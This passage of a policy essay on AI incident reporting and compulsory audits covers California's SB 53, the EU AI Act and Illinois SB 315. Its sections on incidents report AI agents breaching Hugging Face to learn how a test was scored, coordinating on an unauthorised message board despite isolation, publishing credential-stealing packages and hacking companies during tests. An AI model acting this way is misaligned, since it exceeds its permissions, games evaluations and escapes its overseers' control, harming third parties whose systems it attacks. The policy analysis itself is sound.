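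The Act's coverage of internal models is also uncertain, because it generally applies only to models on the EU market. OpenAI said it did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the breach. LawAI thinks the incident came under the Act through the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, during the incident. The definition includes indirect causes, so a report triggered by Sol would have to cover the internal model as well. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report. This gap could become more important, because Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

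In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of packages for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this earlier incident. It also has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty is part of the explanation. A regulator that receives no report cannot tell whether the company decided the law did not apply or failed to notice the incident.

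Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. In Anthropic's cases, Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the other companies to look for such cases or to reveal ones they already knew about, but it doesn't show which. Merken and Scarcella add that US law may not clearly require a company to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in testing unless there is also a data breach, an effect on investors or some other specific trigger.

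### The case for starting with transparency

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53's general approach. Legislating early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 offers a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims.

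A fixed list of tests can go out of date or miss the main danger, like the mattress rules that Polinsky and Shavell cite. But SB 53's approach produces evidence only if companies look for it, and the law gives the state little power to check whether they have. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say that California will need a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

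Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53 in 2025, and two others, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, wanted further amendments. The incident reports that remain in the law impose little burden, since each one needs only a few facts. Arnold and Llerena argue that such short reports could cover many more kinds of event, while more demanding disclosures stay limited to narrow categories.

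Detailed risk assessments are more expensive. If they are due just before a release, staff may rush them to meet the launch date. Arnold and Llerena say that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and similar organisations favour regular reports partly for this reason.

Boilerplate is a more serious problem. Developers have an incentive to promise little in their frameworks, and also to word them vaguely, because vague statements are hard to prove false. The California Legislature passed SB 53 after finding that some developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or detailed enough. Requiring the reports will not make them much more informative if the law doesn't specify how much detail they need.

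### Safe harbours and a duty to detect incidents

A safe harbour would protect companies from penalties for incidents they report. Reporting a serious incident to the AI Office is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the provider can still be fined for whatever caused the incident. LawAI suggests that the EU could shield companies that report, as aviation regulators do. In a weaker version, the AI Office could treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and concentrate on monitoring them.

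The economics favour some form of safe harbour. In the example in the first section, halving the $10 million cost of disclosing a bad result would make testing worthwhile again. However, a regulator can remove only its own penalties, and a company may still lose customers or face lawsuits over bad news. A safe harbour could also excuse real recklessness. It would encourage testing most if it protected companies that reported what they found but kept the penalties for failing to test.

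LawAI proposes expanding California's definition of a critical safety incident so that developers would have to report events such as the theft of unreleased weights, a model's escape from its developer's controls or an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not anyone was hurt. These events are easier to recognise than "materially increased catastrophic risk". But a longer list also gives developers more reason not to notice incidents, so LawAI would require reasonable procedures for detecting them. It says this duty is meant to discourage willful blindness.

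A detection duty is narrower than a testing duty. It would make a developer watch for things going wrong with the models it runs, but one that monitors well could still avoid finding out whether its model can help make a pathogen. LawAI's proposed investigative powers could address this more directly by letting Cal OES compel records and testimony and order a developer to investigate specified questions. LawAI would also replace the summaries of internal-use assessments with quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk.

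In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. According to Constantin, it was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would require developers to look for breaches like the one at Hugging Face, but it would not add a duty to look for dangers unrelated to hacking, such as help with biological weapons.

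On September 18, Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, directing the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by November 16. The changes are to include a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control and the recently reported breaches. Newsom also asked about independent checks and a "kill switch" for frontier models.

The recommendations, published on November 18, go well beyond incident reporting. They would have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and have the power to order a dangerous model's immediate shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on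 legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). If the Legislature adopts the proposal for independent testing, California will require testing regardless of what a developer has promised.

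## Compulsory outside audits in the Illinois law

Illinois is the first American state to make AI developers hire outside auditors. An auditor could expose strategic ignorance by testing a model for dangers the company never considered, or by reviewing the company's records and showing that nobody looked for them. The Illinois law mainly provides for reviewing records.

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047, explained why disclosure by companies is not enough. The value of transparency is "naturally limited by the information these developers have", according to the group's 2025 report, as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The group wanted outsiders to assess the risks of the models themselves. The audit clauses that legislators wrote give auditors a narrower job, which is mostly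 to check whether a company has complied with the law or with its own promises.

### How the audit requirement reached Illinois

California's SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits from January 1, 2026. It would also have required developers to assess their models before release, so an auditor could have reported a missing assessment as a violation. The Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted audit report, according to the bill digest on LegiPlex.

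After the veto, the July 2025 draft of SB 53 revived the idea in a weaker form. Annual audits would have started in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. The auditor would have checked whether a developer followed its safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's safety practices. Auditors who broke the rules could have been fined too.

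Legislators removed the audits in early September. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that catching a company that broke its safety promises would now depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told a hearing that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

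New York also dropped a requirement for independent audits from its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. A version of the bill that the Assembly committee examined in 2025 included the requirement, but the law now in place does not, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes.

In Illinois the clause survived with hardly any opposition. The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

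### What the auditor checks

Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies much of SB 53, including its definition of a large frontier developer. From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that meets that definition later has 90 days to comply.

The audit covers only Section 10 of the Act, although some summaries describe it as covering the whole Act. Section 10 requires companies to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use, and avoid materially misleading statements. The auditor does not have to check whether the company reported critical safety incidents or complied with whistleblower protections, because those duties are in other sections.

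The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to test the models or interview staff.

Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

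The audit report must describe whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out the rules. It must also explain the auditor's method and list the people involved.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and material whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. The state also receives a redacted copy. Officials can ask for access to the report, but under the Act this is also "with redactions", so they may see less than California's Attorney General would have seen under SB 1047.

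A company that fails to have the audit done, or violates its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Illinois Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The law sets no penalty for auditors who do the job badly.

An audit should make a broken promise much easier to detect. If the company had promised a test, annual audits could plausibly raise the chance of detection enough to make a $3 million fine effective in the first section's example. But the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which would be too small in that example even if detection were certain.

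### A test that nobody planned

Suppose that a developer's framework has detailed thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks but doesn't cover chemical weapons, and that the company has never tested whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent.

Section 10 requires the framework to address ten subjects nearly identical to those in SB 53. As under SB 53, a framework that discusses thresholds can probably still omit an important test. The auditor could argue that a framework without a chemical weapons test is incomplete, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with chemical weapons. But the company's defence that it addressed the required subjects is probably closer to the text.

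The statute therefore lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets almost no minimum requirements for what it must contain on each. According to Cooley's summary, the framework "uses third-party evaluators", but the Act only requires the company to describe its approach to using them. The same applies to national standards, international standards and industry best practices. If a recognised standard called for a chemical-weapons test, an auditor could ask how the company had taken the standard into account, but the Act does not clearly require the company to adopt it.

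The auditor, like a whistleblower under SB 53, would have a stronger case if the company had falsely claimed to have assessed the risk. The auditor could expose the false claim by asking for the results. The auditor might also find an email in which an engineer proposed the test and a manager refused to pay for it. The refusal could count against the company's internal controls, and the audit report could describe it even if it broke no promise.

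If there were no false claim and no email, the auditor might notice the gap but could not say whether the model was dangerous. The Act does not require the auditor to run the missing test. The auditor could report that the company had substantially complied, and customers might take this to mean the model was safe.

Defenders of the Illinois approach can reply that frameworks are public, so if three developers test for chemical weapons and a fourth does not, journalists and rivals can criticise the omission. The California working group expected disclosure and verification together to produce a "race to the top", because companies that fell behind good practice would attract scrutiny. An audit makes comparisons between frameworks more reliable by checking whether companies follow what they published.

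But comparison can't reveal a risk that every developer has ignored. Its effect also depends on how much bad publicity hurts a company. A firm may prefer some criticism for a vague framework to an audit that finds it has broken a detailed one.

### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

Even a good list of tests is of little use if auditors don't report honestly. The best field evidence on this comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the plants chose and paid the auditors.

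The researchers left about half of 473 plants under this system. For the other half, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. The reforms made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

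The Illinois system is close to Gujarat's ordinary one. The developer picks and pays the auditor, and can hire someone else the following year. The ban on paying for a particular result helps only a little, because an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to please the client. The Act does not provide for random assignment, central payment or repeat checks.

The comparison is imperfect because a second technician can check a pollution reading against a legal limit, whereas much of an AI audit is a judgement about documents and management. AI auditors will also have very few potential clients, which could make them more reluctant to offend each one but also means that journalists and regulators can study every published report. Since the trial changed several things at once, it can't show which change Illinois most needs to copy. It also measured whether auditors reported known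 pollutants truthfully, so it can't show whether they would look for unlisted ones.

### Standards, shortages and support from developers

Business groups object that AI auditing is not ready to be compulsory. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter about a related bill from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups. The groups called the field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits.

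The objection about standards is serious for Illinois, which requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without saying which. Ordinary auditing methods may be enough to check whether a company ran a test it had promised, but they are much less useful for judging whether the test was any good.

The shortage of auditors may be easier to solve. The Assembly committee argued in 2025 that government should help create a market for auditors where one would not develop on its own, and proposed a delay of about four years. Illinois allowed about 18 months between signing the Act and requiring audits. If few firms are ready by 2028, developers may have to choose between inexperienced auditors and ones that already do other work for them. The Act does not specify whether such work counts as a financial interest.

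In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. He also signed AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. Neither law requires frontier developers to be audited, but both could make it easier to introduce compulsory audits later.

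Besides the auditor's fee, an audit can create legal risk. Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review how legal privilege applies to the process. This could discourage staff from writing down their doubts, a problem that Casper and colleagues wanted documentation rules to prevent.

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless supported the Illinois bill. They may want to prove that they keep their promises, or to hold less careful rivals to the same rules. Their support may also indicate that the bill requires little beyond what they already do. Anthropic had said that SB 53, whose requirements Illinois largely copied, would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed.

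### Looking beyond compliance

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows what outsiders can add when they examine what AI systems did as well as a company's paperwork. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

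Outsiders could hardly have established this without OpenAI's cooperation. The finding about motive is also relevant to whether the breach fell under SB 53's deception category. But METR was investigating a breach that was already public. Voluntary access is less likely to expose strategic ignorance, because a company that would rather not know about a danger has little reason to invite outsiders to look for it.

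The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would make broader access compulsory. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that large frontier developers would have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation twice a year and give it timely access to staff and records. The organisation would judge whether the developer's framework was adequate as well as whether the developer had followed it, so it could criticise a framework with no chemical-weapons test even if the developer had kept every promise in it.

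Licensing would also give auditors a reason to follow the rules, because the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could suspend or revoke the licence of one that broke them. But the developer would still hire the auditor, so part of the conflict of interest found in Gujarat would remain.

Anthropic's proposal, also from June 2026, would give an independent evaluator access to the company's most capable models and unredacted risk reports. The evaluator would publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the company's main claims. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for compulsory third-party testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A developer could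 not avoid a test in one of these areas by omitting that area from its framework. Chemical weapons are not on the list, so the company in the example above might still avoid a test.

The SAFE AI Act, another draft in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). These evaluators would not need to please a company to be hired again. They would still need enough expertise to know what to look for and enough authority to run tests the company had not planned.

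A developer can comply with the Illinois Act by following a federal regime that the state has approved. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the regime must also require independent audits. California and New York do not set this condition.
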